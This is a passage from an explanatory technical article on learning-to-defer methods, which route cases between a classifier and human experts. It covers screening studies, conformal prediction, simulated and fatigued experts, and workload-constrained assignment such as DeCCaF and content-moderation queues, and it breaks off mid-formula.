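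They also describe the single-reader version as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. The accuracy claim is harder to accept, because sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, or about 13 of the 414 cancers, while specificity was 0.4 points higher. Their statistical tests counted a result as no worse if it was within 5 points, which is a wide margin when each point of sensitivity represents about four women with cancer.

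The US test used a different manufacturer's model and a single reader. Specificity rose from the reader's 84.5% to 90.9%, with 53% fewer reads. Sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered it by about 3 points.

A locked model may also be used on patients unlike those it was trained on. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved the first diagnostic model to a new American screening centre, its accuracy fell. They refitted only the deferral rule, using local cases. The combined system's specificity was 3.2 points higher than that of the local readers, with no significant loss of sensitivity and 55% fewer reads.

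The score can also carry some information about patient characteristics that the rule is not given. In the English data, the model had much lower specificity than the readers for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases without using age as an input, and recovered much of the lost specificity, though it did not beat the readers for that group.

#### Tuberculosis

Dvijotham and colleagues studied tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays of 23,954 people from three screening centres in Dhaka, using half for fitting and half for testing. The decision was whether to order a laboratory test, and the result of that test was the ground truth. All five commercial systems they tried were better than the radiologists. Deferring some cases to the radiologists still cut false positives by 5–15% for three of the systems, with a radiologist reading the X-ray of one in every three or four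 people. The other two systems, which were the most accurate, did not improve significantly.

To find out whether a better rule could have helped the two strongest systems, the researchers allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges and fitted them directly on the test cases. Fitting on the test cases overstates performance, so the result is an upper limit for any rule that uses the score alone. For these two systems, that limit was barely above the performance of the model by itself. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it buys a system. The limit does not apply to a rule that also uses the image, since such a rule might distinguish between two patients with the same score.

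#### What a replay of old records leaves out

All these results come from simulations on stored data, and Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work "purely theoretical". CoDoC never sent a case to a clinician, so whenever the rule deferred, the researchers used the decision a clinician had made years earlier.

The replay assumes that radiologists read middle-range cases as accurately when they get only those cases as when easy ones are mixed in. The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that. The replay also assumes that the clinician hasn't seen the model's opinion, and it scores only one disease, although a radiologist looking for tuberculosis may notice something else on the X-ray. Variation between readers was less of a problem, since the rule improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader in the English data, including readers whose past answers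 it had not used. Answering the other questions requires prospective studies, in which the system routes patients as they arrive.

### Doubt about the deferral decision

A deferral rule outputs "defer" or "don't defer" even when there is almost no evidence for either choice. If a radiologist's accuracy on some kind of image, estimated from the records, is 72% and the model's is 70%, the model could easily be the more accurate of the two.

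*Conformal prediction* expresses such doubt as a set of possible answers. For an ordinary classifier, the developer takes labelled held-out cases and records 1 minus the probability the model gave each true label. Suppose 90% of these values are at most 0.8. The set for a new case then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, the set contains the true label about 90% of the time, however poor the model is, though a poor model produces larger sets.

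*Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the deferral rule. The rule's output can be "defer", "don't defer" or both, where "both" means it is unclear whether the classifier or the expert is more likely to be right. The system can then abstain or look for a consensus between the two. Fang and Nalisnick's earlier version, built on the one-vs-all loss, improved on the usual rule on CIFAR-10 under both policies. Abstaining leaves the case open, however, and a consensus requires a human answer.

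Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, use conformal sets to do without a trained deferral model. If the classifier's set holds one label, the system accepts it. If the set holds several, the case goes to the expert who is best at telling those particular labels apart. To find that expert, the system takes each expert's past answers, keeps only those where both the answer and the truth are in the set, and computes the share that were right. For a photograph that could be a cat or a dog, an expert who rarely confuses the two wins over a colleague with a better overall record who often does. (Two years earlier, Verma, Barrejon and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, had used conformal methods to choose a group of experts to consult, but after a trained rule had decided to defer.)

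Adding or removing an expert requires only a table of that person's past answers. On CIFAR-10H, Bary and colleagues used 1,500 answers per expert, compared with 50,000 for the trained methods. On images of skin lesions, they used 840, compared with 8,000. When data were scarce, their method needed up to 91.3% fewer expert labels to match the trained methods. The comparison is partly artificial, because the skin experts were simulated and most of the 50,000 answers were generated from real people's error patterns.

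In a later test on CIFAR-10H with real answers, one version of the system was 99.6% accurate, compared with 92.4% for the model alone and 98.9% for a policy of always asking the most accurate available person. It still sent 63% of the images to people. The advantage over that policy disappeared when the system had only about 15 past answers per label for each expert, although in practice nobody could tell from so few answers who the most accurate person was.

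The method assumes an expert is equally good on every image of a class. The size of the set also reflects only the model's uncertainty, so in the example type C would probably go to the person along with type B. The developer can limit this only by adjusting the error rate allowed for the sets, which affects all cases.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes the cost of a review and the reviewer's error rate in the deferral rule. In the simplest case, if a wrong answer costs \$500, a review costs \$20 and reviewers err 5% of the time, deferring a case costs \$45 on average, including the reviewers' mistakes. Deferring therefore saves money once the model's chance of error exceeds 9%. The method also uses a separate cut-off for each class when it builds its sets of possible labels. With a single cut-off,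 the sets could contain the true label 90% of the time overall but leave out a rare disease for most of the patients who have it.

### What a fixed model gives up

A post-hoc rule cannot adapt the classifier to the cases it keeps, so it cannot produce the 12 extra right answers that came from retraining in the example. This limitation matters mainly for small models. Dvijotham and colleagues expect that manufacturers, who can retrain their own models, might gain something from joint training.

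Errors in the base model's probabilities also carry over to a post-hoc rule's deferral decisions, and errors in the fitted rule add to them. Narasimhan and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their estimators.

In return, the developer saves much work whenever something changes. Bary and colleagues found that, for most earlier joint and trained methods, the reported training took more than 200 passes through the data, often with several thousand labelled cases, and that a change of staff could mean retraining from scratch. A small rule on top of a fixed model takes far less computing to refit. It still needs recent cases with both a human answer and a reliable diagnosis, which can be slow to collect. In the English mammography data, establishing the diagnosis took up to 39 months of follow-up.

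## Estimating how accurate the people are

Joint, separate and post-hoc methods mostly learn from cases that have both a true label and the expert's answer. Verma and colleagues describe the standard setup for multiple experts as one in which every expert answers every training case. With ten radiologists and 50,000 images, that would mean 500,000 readings. The methods also assume that an expert's accuracy on a given kind of case never changes, so that answers collected last year still reflect how accurate the expert is today.

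A developer needs more answers from the person when the person and the model are closer in accuracy. In the example of 1,000 cases, the person gets 90% of type B right and the model 70%. Fifty answers on type B estimate the person's accuracy with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 4 points, which is small enough to show that the person is more accurate. On type C, the person's 55% is only 5 points below the model's 60%. Shrinking the standard error to a third of that gap takes about 890 answers, and since one case in ten is type C, a random sample would need about 8,900 cases to include that many. But sending type C to the person by mistake would mean only five fewer right answers per 1,000 cases.

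### Simulated experts

Few data sets contain that many human answers, so most researchers simulate the expert. A typical example is Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 expert, who is always right on some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and guesses on the rest. An expert who knows five classes is right 55% of the time. *Cost sensitive learning to defer to multiple experts with workload constraints*, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tests its method on teams of nine simulated fraud analysts.

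Simulated experts' accuracy varies much more between classes than real people's does. On CIFAR-10, the simulated expert is right 10% of the time on one class and 100% on another, whereas the crowd workers behind CIFAR-10H were right on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses. The simulated expert is also as likely to recognise a blurred cat as a clear one, but real people tend to fail on blurred images, as the model often does. A simulation can show that a method finds a strong pattern of expertise, but not that real experts have one.

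### Filling in missing answers

If the expert has answered only some of the training cases, a developer can use those answers to predict the rest, which statisticians call *imputation*. Mozannar and Sontag's system for CIFAR-10, described earlier, used imputation to reach 96.29% accuracy, compared with 95.09% for separate training. The system only had to predict whether the expert would be right on each of the 50,000 unanswered images, because the softmax loss doesn't depend on which wrong label the expert picks.

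The imputed answers may not have contributed much to this result. Mozannar and Sontag trained another network on the unanswered images as an ordinary classifier, then continued training it with the deferral loss on the 5,000 answered ones. Without imputation, this version was 96.03% accurate, which differs from the imputed version's accuracy by about the stated uncertainty in either figure. It also answered 61% of the images itself, compared with 52% for the imputed version.

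Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, fill in the expert's missing answers so that any deferral algorithm designed for complete data can use them. They first train a network on the true labels, which are plentiful, to turn each case into a compact set of features. A second model learns the expert's abilities from those features and the few available answers, and generates artificial answers for all the other cases. In tests with simulated experts and with real radiologists' answers, a small number of answers per class was enough for the combined system to beat both the model alone and the person alone.

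Imputation adds no information about the person. If a radiologist is poor at spotting a rare condition and none of the cases they answered include it, the second model may fill in their usual accuracy for thousands of cases, and training will treat these guesses as observations.

A probabilistic form of learning to defer, published in 2025, keeps some of the uncertainty about missing answers. It uses *expectation-maximisation*, a standard method for incomplete data that alternates between two steps. The algorithm estimates the probability of each possible missing answer under the current model, then refits the model with each possibility weighted by its probability. If a radiologist hasn't read an image but has an estimated 70% chance of answering "pneumonia", the image counts as 0.7 of that answer and 0.3 of the other. The method can use cases that have answers from only some of the experts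 or from none.

Feedzai's method needs one expert's answer per case, which ordinary work produces when each alert goes to a single analyst. It learns from these records to predict the probability of human error.

A developer who can still collect experts' answers can choose which cases to ask about. Charusaie and colleagues designed active learning schemes that pick the cases on which an expert's answer would be most useful. With several experts, the developer also has to choose whom to ask. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) assume that the true labels are already known and query only some of the experts on each training case. They point out that querying every expert would undermine the purpose of deferral, which is to use experts sparingly.

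### Choosing among several experts

With several experts, as with one, the best rule is to compare the classifier's chance of being right with each expert's and give the case to whichever is most likely to be right. Verma and colleagues extended both the softmax and the one-vs-all loss to several experts, with one deferral output per expert, and proved that both losses remain consistent. An earlier method, which learned a weight for the classifier and each expert, was not consistent.

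With the softmax loss, however, an error about one expert spreads to the others. If $p_{\perp,j}$ is the output for deferring to expert $j$, the estimate of that expert's accuracy is

$$a_j=\frac{p_{\perp,j}}{1-\sum_{i}p_{\perp,i}},$$

where the sum runs over all the experts. Suppose two experts are right 80% and 60% of the time on some kind of case. The ideal outputs are 0.333 and 0.25, and the formula recovers 0.8 and 0.6. If the network wrongly outputs 0.35 for the second expert, the estimate for the *first* rises to 1.05, although that expert's own output has not changed. The one-vs-all loss estimates each expert separately and avoids this, though Verma and colleagues found trade-offs between the two losses in practice.

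Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) proposed another family of surrogate losses in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, with a more practical guarantee than consistency. Their bounds limit how far the system's error can be from the lowest error achievable with a given family of models when training has brought the surrogate loss close to its minimum.

### People who were not in the training data

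All these losses estimate the accuracy of particular people, so the system has no output for a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital who covers a shift. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) treats each available expert as a draw from a population with similar training, so that a system can learn from some members to estimate the accuracy of others.

Modeling the average expert is simple, but it fails when experts differ widely in accuracy. Tailor and colleagues simulated three experts who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time on a yes-or-no task. A classifier could perfectly label two of the three clusters of cases, but the third was an even mix of both labels that it could not separate. A system built on the average expert, who is right 59% of the time, used the same rule whoever was present, so it deferred too much to the worst expert and too little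 to the best. A system that adapted to the individual deferred no cases to the worst expert and the whole mixed cluster to the best.

To adapt to a new person, the system needs a *context set*, a small sample of that person's answers on cases with known labels. A radiologist could supply one by diagnosing a few old images before her shift. Tailor and colleagues tried two ways to use it. The first takes a system trained for the average expert and briefly trains it further on the new answers. The second converts each example in the context set into a list of numbers, averages the lists into a profile of the person, and gives that profile to the deferral rule along with the new case. This method is a form of *meta-learning*, in which the network is trained on context sets from many experts so that it can use a new one without further training.

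A profile averaged over all of a person's past examples can miss what that person is especially good at. An improved version of the network gives more weight to past examples that resemble the current case, so its estimate for a photograph of a car depends mainly on how the person did on cars. This helped in a test where experts knew only some of the subclasses within a broader class.

In the tests, each context set contained 50 of an expert's answers for photographs and traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. The system was trained with ten simulated experts, then tested with five of them and five new ones. It clearly beat the average-expert system when each expert had a different speciality, but its advantage shrank as the experts' abilities became more alike. Without a context set, one version left nearly 99% of cases to the classifier, which is a cautious choice only if the classifier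 is accurate.

In *L2CU*, Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026) object that this method assumes every training expert has labelled every training case. Tailor and colleagues' formulas do allow different experts to label different cases, but their experiments used all ten simulated experts throughout. Training still requires many expert answers, a problem that *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses.

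Other methods reduce a person to a few numbers, so the system never needs to know who the person is. One, called EA-L2D, uses only the person's estimated accuracy on each class. Pitawela and colleagues sort people into types by the mistakes they make. They take 20 labels per class from each training annotator and group annotators with similar errors, such as those who often mistake horses for deer. For each group $k$, they estimate a table

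$$T_k(c,n)=\text{share of class-}c\text{ cases that the group labels } n.$$

A new person labels a few cases from each class, and the system assigns that person to the closest group. It then combines the person's answer with the model's instead of deferring. A deferral rule could use the same table, though, since $T_k(c,c)$ is the group's accuracy on class $c$. The method works best if people's errors fall into a few types, because a person with an unusual weakness still gets the profile of the nearest group.

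Bary and colleagues' method needs only a small table of a new person's past answers, but they leave people with no past answers to future work.

### Accuracy that changes over time

Even when a person's accuracy has been measured well, it may vary over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, in which specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. That is about 110 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Overall accuracy may not have fallen, because readers who flag more women may also find more cancers. Mou and colleagues also cite an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The trainees' drafts generally became less similar to the final, senior-reviewed versions over the working day, with some recovery around midday.

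Large changes in accuracy were rare among the 2,571 crowd workers of CIFAR-10H, who labelled 200 photographs each. Mou and colleagues found 18 workers whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of the session, and nine of those had failed the attention checks.

A change in the person's accuracy, or an error in estimating it, affects the deferral decision only if it changes whether the person or the model comes out as more likely to be right. The system should keep deferring type B cases as long as the person's accuracy on them stays above the model's 70%.

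Mou and colleagues' system uses a recurrent network, which reads cases in order and keeps a running summary of what it has seen. At case $t$, it updates the summary $z$ by

$$z_t=\psi(z_{t-1},\,f_t,\,o_{t-1}),$$

where $f_t$ describes the current image and $o_{t-1}$ records whether the expert's last checked answer was right. The deferral score depends on $z_t$. If the classifier answered the previous case, there is no new outcome for the expert, so $o$ keeps its old value. They also tried a simpler version with a separate deferral output for each of the 50 positions in a sequence.

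The main test used simulated experts whose accuracy varied in the same way as that of three of the 18 crowd workers. The table gives system accuracy in per cent.

| Worker's pattern | Rule that ignores time | One output per position | Recurrent network | Recurrent network, no outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly perfect, then a collapse | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| Temporary lapse, then recovery | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
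| Gradual decline, partial recovery | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

The last column shows that recent outcomes contributed very little. Nearly all the gain came from knowing *when* the worker would do badly, which the network had learned because the expert followed the same curve in training. The gains were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the workers' real answers, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. But they had derived the training curves from those same answers, whereas a real service would not know in advance that a worker would lose interest after 120 images.

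Outcomes helped more when the expert departed from the learned pattern. Mou and colleagues lowered the expert's accuracy by a further 15 points for five steps. During those steps, the recurrent network's advantage over the rule that ignores time fell from 3.3 to 2.4 points for the first worker and from 2.2 to 0.7 for the second. Outcomes accounted for 0.6 points of the remaining advantage for the first worker and 0.4 for the second. The learned pattern can also make the network less accurate than the rule that ignores time. This happened, by 1.6 points, when sequences continued past the 50 steps used in training and the third worker did 10 points worse than at step 50.

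A test on chest X-rays gives some idea of how much ordinary fatigue matters. Mou and colleagues took the weekly rhythm from the trainees' reports and scaled it to the range of accuracy individual radiologists had shown on such images (69.5% to 88.5%). The resulting drift was too small to change the deferral decisions over the week, so they multiplied the swings within a day by three or six, and they present this as a stress test. With the amplified drift, the recurrent network raised the system's average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 on one version of the week and from 0.774 to 0.806 on another. (AUROC is the chance that a patient with a condition gets a higher score than one without it.) A time-aware rule can therefore follow large swings, but there is little evidence that a typical radiologist's swings are large enough to need one.

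### Fatigue that depends on the deferrals themselves

In Mou and colleagues' simulations, the expert tires with the clock, however few cases the system defers. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead make fatigue depend on the number of cases the person has handled, $\rho$. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along the curve

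$$w(\rho)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\rho_0)}},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the workload at which half of the decline has happened and $k$ sets how steep it is. In one of their examples, accuracy peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%, with $k=0.1$. If $\rho_0$ is 75 cases, the person is right 98% of the time after 50 cases, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

If the person tires as they work, each deferral makes them slightly less accurate on every later case. A rule based only on the current case may fill the person's best hour with cases where they beat the model by 2 points, and then send them type B cases when they are too tired to help. Zhang and colleagues train the rule by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the number of right answers over a whole session. The rule uses the case and the person's workload so far, and penalties in training keep the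 share of deferred cases within set limits.

They report higher accuracy than earlier methods at every level of coverage on four image sets, including for simulated people with fatigue patterns that the rule was not trained on. But the simulation builds in the regularities the method relies on. The simulated people make errors at random, regardless of how hard the image is, and don't recover from fatigue until the next session. The trainees' reports suggest that some recovery happens around midday, which a counter that only goes up cannot represent.

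### Learning while the system is running

Both fatigue methods train before the system goes into service. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that updates the rule after each case, while experts come and go and their abilities change. If the system defers to one expert, it receives feedback only on whether that expert was right, not on whether the classifier or another expert would have been. If it answers the case itself and is wrong, it does not receive the true label.

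The system sometimes chooses at random among all the labels and available experts, so that it keeps learning about options it would otherwise ignore. In the theoretical version, it does this with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at case $t$ (capped at one half), which is 10% at case 1,000 and 1% at case 1,000,000. The system gives more weight to outcomes from unlikely choices. If it picks an expert it had a 2% chance of picking, the outcome gets a weight of 50, because it would choose something else on about 49 of every 50 similar occasions.

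Dang and colleagues compare their system's loss over $T$ cases with that of the best single rule of the same form. Under technical assumptions about linear models, they prove that the expected extra loss grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$. The bound on the extra loss per case falls only tenfold when the number of cases grows a thousandfold. They tested a variant on 100,000 Reuters news stories with three simulated experts. Each expert at first knew two of the four topics and gradually switched to the other two, but the system's accuracy still rose over the run.

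This much experimentation is easier to accept at a news service than at a hospital, where a random choice may send a patient's scan to the reader least likely to be right.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Random choices help because any system that learns from its own deferrals observes an expert's answers only on the cases it defers. If it overestimates the expert's accuracy, it keeps deferring, and the errors it observes correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low can last indefinitely, because the system may defer too few cases to correct it.

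Suppose a system starts with five type B answers from the person in the example, who is right 90% of the time. There is an 8% chance that three or fewer are right. If so, the person appears at most 60% accurate, below the model's 70%, and the system stops deferring type B cases. It then gets no more answers that could correct the mistake, and it loses 40 right answers in every 1,000 cases. Mou and colleagues note the same danger when a person's accuracy drifts, because a system that rarely defers can't detect that a tired expert has recovered. They suggest deferring occasionally to check.

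Deferred cases are also a biased sample. If a system defers mainly blurred images, an expert's accuracy on those images will understate their accuracy on clear ones. A service can avoid both problems without putting anyone at risk by occasionally giving people old cases with known answers, though this takes up some of their working time. People may also behave differently on these test cases if they can tell them from real ones.

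How much a system can learn also depends on when the true outcome becomes known. In some services, it eventually becomes known for every case, whether the model or a person answered. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes a setting like this, where the system can always check its own prediction but sees an expert's answer only if it has paid for it, so only the expert's record has gaps. In cancer screening, the outcome may take years to appear, so a system cannot use it to detect that a reader is tired this afternoon.

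### When the true label is another opinion

Often no biopsy or laboratory test is available to confirm the correct label, so the majority opinion of several people is used as the "true" label. This distorts the estimate of each person's accuracy. Suppose three readers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 89.6% of the time. Each of the three appears 84% accurate when scored against that majority, because their own vote helped decide the label. A fourth reader with the same ability who did not vote on the label appears only 74% accurate.

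The distortion is worst for the most accurate people. A specialist who is right 95% of the time would agree with the majority of those three readers on only 86% of cases, because many of the specialist's apparent errors are the majority's. A classifier trained on majority labels may learn the majority's habits and score higher than the specialist. The deferral rule would then withhold cases from the specialist, even though the specialist is the most likely to get them right.

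Some methods can train without clean labels. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) is designed for training sets with several unreliable labels per case and no verified one. Pitawela and colleagues use an algorithm to estimate a consensus label from the annotators' answers. But they still need a small set of cases with clean labels to assess each new person, and they also test the finished system on clean labels. A consensus can remove errors that annotators make independently, but if most of them share a mistaken belief, the consensus label will be wrong and those who answer correctly will be scored as wrong.

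## Deferring when people's time is limited

The methods described so far mostly assume that someone is free to answer every deferred case. Suppose instead that the person in the example of 1,000 cases has time for only 100 reviews. The system's accuracy then depends on which 100 cases they get:

| Cases sent to the person | Right answers | System accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 886 | 88.6% |
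| The 100 least confident (type C) | 881 | 88.1% |
| 100 picked at random | 887.4 on average | 88.7% |
| 100 with the largest expected benefit (type B) | 906 | 90.6% |

Ranking cases by the model's confidence sends only type C cases to the person, who is less accurate than the model on them, so it does worse than choosing cases at random. Raghu and colleagues ranked their retinal images by expected benefit, which is the person's chance of being right minus the model's. In this example, that ranking sends type B cases to the person, and each review adds 0.2 right answers on average. The two rankings are the same if the person is equally accurate on every case, because the benefit then depends only on the model's accuracy.

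### Turning a budget into a threshold

If all the cases are available at once, the system can sort them by expected benefit from review and defer from the top until the reviews run out. The expected benefit of the last case that fits is the threshold. A case below it could get a review only by displacing one that would gain more. A larger budget lowers the threshold, but never below zero. With 300 reviews available, the system in the example should use 200 on type B cases and leave the other 100 unused.

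Many services have to decide on each case as it arrives, without knowing which cases will come later that day. The developer can set the threshold from past data, for example at the score that 10% of last month's cases exceeded. On a day with 1,500 cases instead of 1,000, that threshold defers about 150 cases to a person who has time for 100. It also defers too many if the number of cases stays at 1,000 but the share of type B goes up.

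Chance alone can also push deferrals above the number of cases people can review. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 cases a day, and each of the day's 1,000 cases independently has a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold. The system will then defer more than 100 cases on nearly half of all days. A stricter threshold that defers 8.2% on average would exceed the limit on only about 2% of days, but it would leave about 18 reviews unused on a typical day. The service could instead wait until the end of the day and rank all the cases together, which uses the capacity exactly but delays every answer.

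Other kinds of budget don't solve this problem. DeSalvo and colleagues limit the number of expert answers that a developer collects for training, but that limit doesn't affect how many cases the finished system defers. A fixed penalty for each consultation makes deferrals rarer, but the penalty is the same on quiet and busy days.

### Dividing cases among a team

With several people, each has a limit of their own. A rule that looks at one case at a time sends everything to the best person, if one person is best at everything. The obvious repair is to send each case to the best person who still has room, but the result then depends on the order of arrival. Suppose two fraud analysts each have time for one more case, and their chances of being right are:

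| | First case | Second case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Analyst 2 | 90% | 60% |

The first case goes to analyst 1, who is slightly better at it, and the second has to go to analyst 2. The expected number of right answers is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Swapping the two cases gives 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80.

DeCCaF, the Feedzai method from *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, finds such swaps by assigning a whole batch of cases together. One model estimates the probability that a bank account application is fraudulent. A second takes the application and an analyst's identity, and estimates the probability that this analyst will judge it correctly. Because the second model covers the whole team, one analyst's decisions can improve its estimates for another, which helps when each has decided few cases.

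A solver then chooses the assignment. Let $P_{i,a}$ be the estimated chance of a right decision if option $a$ decides case $i$, where the options are the classifier and each analyst. Let $A_{i,a}$ be 1 if the case goes to that option and 0 otherwise. The solver looks for

$$\max_{A}\ \sum_i\sum_a P_{i,a}\,A_{i,a}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_a A_{i,a}=1 \text{ for each case},\quad \sum_i A_{i,j}= H_j \text{ for each analyst } j,$$

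where $H_j$ is the number of cases analyst $j$ handles in the batch. Replacing the last equals sign with "at most" turns the quota into a limit. Proving that an assignment is the best possible can take extremely long, so Feedzai's researchers stopped the solver early. More than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement.

The method also allows for errors of different cost. In the main tests, rejecting an honest applicant cost 0.057 times as much as accepting a fraudulent one, so one missed fraud was as bad as about 18 false alarms. Both models train on examples weighted by these costs. If an application has a 10% chance of fraud, the classifier's weighted estimate is

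$$\frac{0.1\times 1}{0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.057}\approx 0.66,$$

so it rejects the application, as it should at these costs.

The weighting correctly ranks the options for a single application, but it is not enough to decide which applications should get the best analysts. The solver values a point of weighted accuracy equally on every application. With these costs, however, a point is worth about 3.5 times as much on an application with a 50% chance of fraud as on one with a 10% chance, because the expected cost of a wrong decision is higher.

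#### When staff are absent

The limits $H_j$ are used only in the last step, so a manager can change them for each shift without retraining anything. The DeCCaF paper also argues against training the classifier jointly with the deferral rule, because joint training leaves the classifier weakest on the cases meant for people, and it has to decide those cases when people are away.

The example shows how much this can matter. The retrained classifier gave up accuracy on type B, where it fell from 70% to 40%, in return for small gains on types A and C. The table gives the number of right answers out of 1,000 when all available reviews go to type B:

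| Reviews available | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 926 | 938 |
| 100 | 906 | 888 |
| 0 | 886 | 838 |

Retraining gains 12 right answers at full staffing and loses 18 when half the reviews are missing.

#### Tests with simulated analysts

Feedzai's researchers tested DeCCaF on a public set of one million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, generated from anonymised real ones. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these about equally among the classifier and nine simulated analysts. Because the analysts decided about 90% of the alerts, the test is better evidence about dividing work among analysts than about dividing it between people and a machine.

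The table shows weighted errors per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a false alarm as 0.057. The columns differ in the share of honest applications that the alert model flags.

| Who decides | 5% flagged | 15% flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody: reject every alert | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| One-vs-all method, best person with room | 3.63 | 3.55 |
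| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Across these scenarios and four others with different cost ratios, DeCCaF's average cost was 6% to 15% lower than the one-vs-all method's. The advantage could have been chance in one scenario, where false alarms cost only a fifth as much as in the table and DeCCaF beat random assignment in 56% of the 25 test runs. At that cost ratio, its estimates of which decisions an analyst would get right were worse than random guesses.

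An earlier data set from the same group gave a less favourable result. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, added the decisions of 50 simulated analysts to the bank account applications. Each analyst starts from the true label and gets it wrong with a probability that depends on the application:

$$\Pr(\text{reject}\mid\text{honest})=\sigma\big(\beta_0-\alpha\,s(x)\big),\qquad \Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{fraud})=\sigma\big(\beta_1+\alpha\,s(x)\big).$$

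Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $s(x)$ is a weighted sum of the applicant's details and the alert model's score. $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ set how often the analyst makes each kind of error, and $\alpha$ sets how much the errors vary between applications. An analyst whose weights favour high incomes, for example, wrongly rejects fewer rich applicants but misses more fraud among them.

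The standard analysts use about twelve details on average, along with the alert model's score. Others use fewer details, follow the score closely, or more often wrongly reject applicants aged 50 or over. The data set also specifies working conditions, so researchers can test a rule on a shift with half the team absent or on batches of 250 cases instead of 5,000. Alves and colleagues ran 300 test scenarios.

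Their simplest rule declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, sent the next highest to random analysts until the team was full, and accepted the rest. Two other rules used estimates of each analyst's errors to assign cases. With the full mix of analysts, the random rule did best under all the working conditions they reported. In one typical scenario, its errors cost 755, compared with 789 for a solver that optimised the whole batch and 918 for the model alone. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little fraud to estimate each analyst's errors well. The solver beat random assignment when every analyst on the team had simpler habits, such as following the model's score.

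An optimal assignment therefore depends on accurate estimates, and DeCCaF's better results also come from simulated analysts. Real analysts may be harder to predict, and they may object to how the assignments affect their records. The DeCCaF paper warns that a system could give the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, whose measured accuracy would then drop. It suggests regularly giving everyone some random cases, which allow a fair comparison and supply new training data.

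#### Cases unlike the training data

Estimates of accuracy are least reliable on unfamiliar cases. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) propose switching between deferral rules according to how unfamiliar a case is, while still respecting costs and limits on each person's work. Pearson's earlier thesis of the same title (2024) describes two methods of this kind.

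The first method reduces the classifier's confidence on applications unlike those in its training data, and moves the estimate of each analyst's accuracy towards that analyst's overall average. The second uses conformal prediction to give each application a set of possible labels. If an application looks unlike both the honest and the fraudulent ones in the training data, the set is empty, and the application goes to a person without any comparison of accuracies. The rest go through ordinary learning to defer.

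Pearson scrambled the details of 20% of the test alerts and sent 40% of all alerts to five simulated analysts. With heavy scrambling, the error cost per 100 alerts was 4.83 under the conformal method, 5.48 under the first method, and 5.89 under ordinary learning to defer. When only the numerical details were scrambled, the costs were 5.06, 4.93 and 5.07 respectively, differences within the margin of error. Ordinary learning to defer did worse than plain abstention in about 78% of the scenarios with more scrambling, but did better in about 94% of those with less scrambling and many deferrals.

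The simulation makes people look unusually good at handling strange cases because simulated analysts start from the true label. Scrambling an application doesn't hide the truth from them as it would from a real analyst who had to read it.

### Cases that wait in a queue

A daily limit doesn't account for how long each case waits. In content moderation, for example, a harmful post does damage for as long as people can see it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month per reviewer.

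In their model, the system immediately decides whether each new post stays up and whether it joins a queue for human review. Platforms commonly review posts whose estimated harm lies between two fixed thresholds. When many borderline posts arrive together, the queue grows and reviews come too late. When few arrive, reviewers sit idle when they could be correcting the system's mistakes on other posts.

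Lykouris and Weng illustrate the two extremes with an example in which one new post arrives per period and a reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review in each period. If the system sends no posts for review, the reviewer has nothing to do. If it sends every post, the queue grows by about one post every two periods. Before long, each review comes after people have stopped viewing the post, so the reviewer corrects almost nothing that matters.

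Their rule, *BACID*, admits a post of type $k$ to the queue when

$$\beta\, r_k\,\ell_k \;\ge\; Q_k,$$

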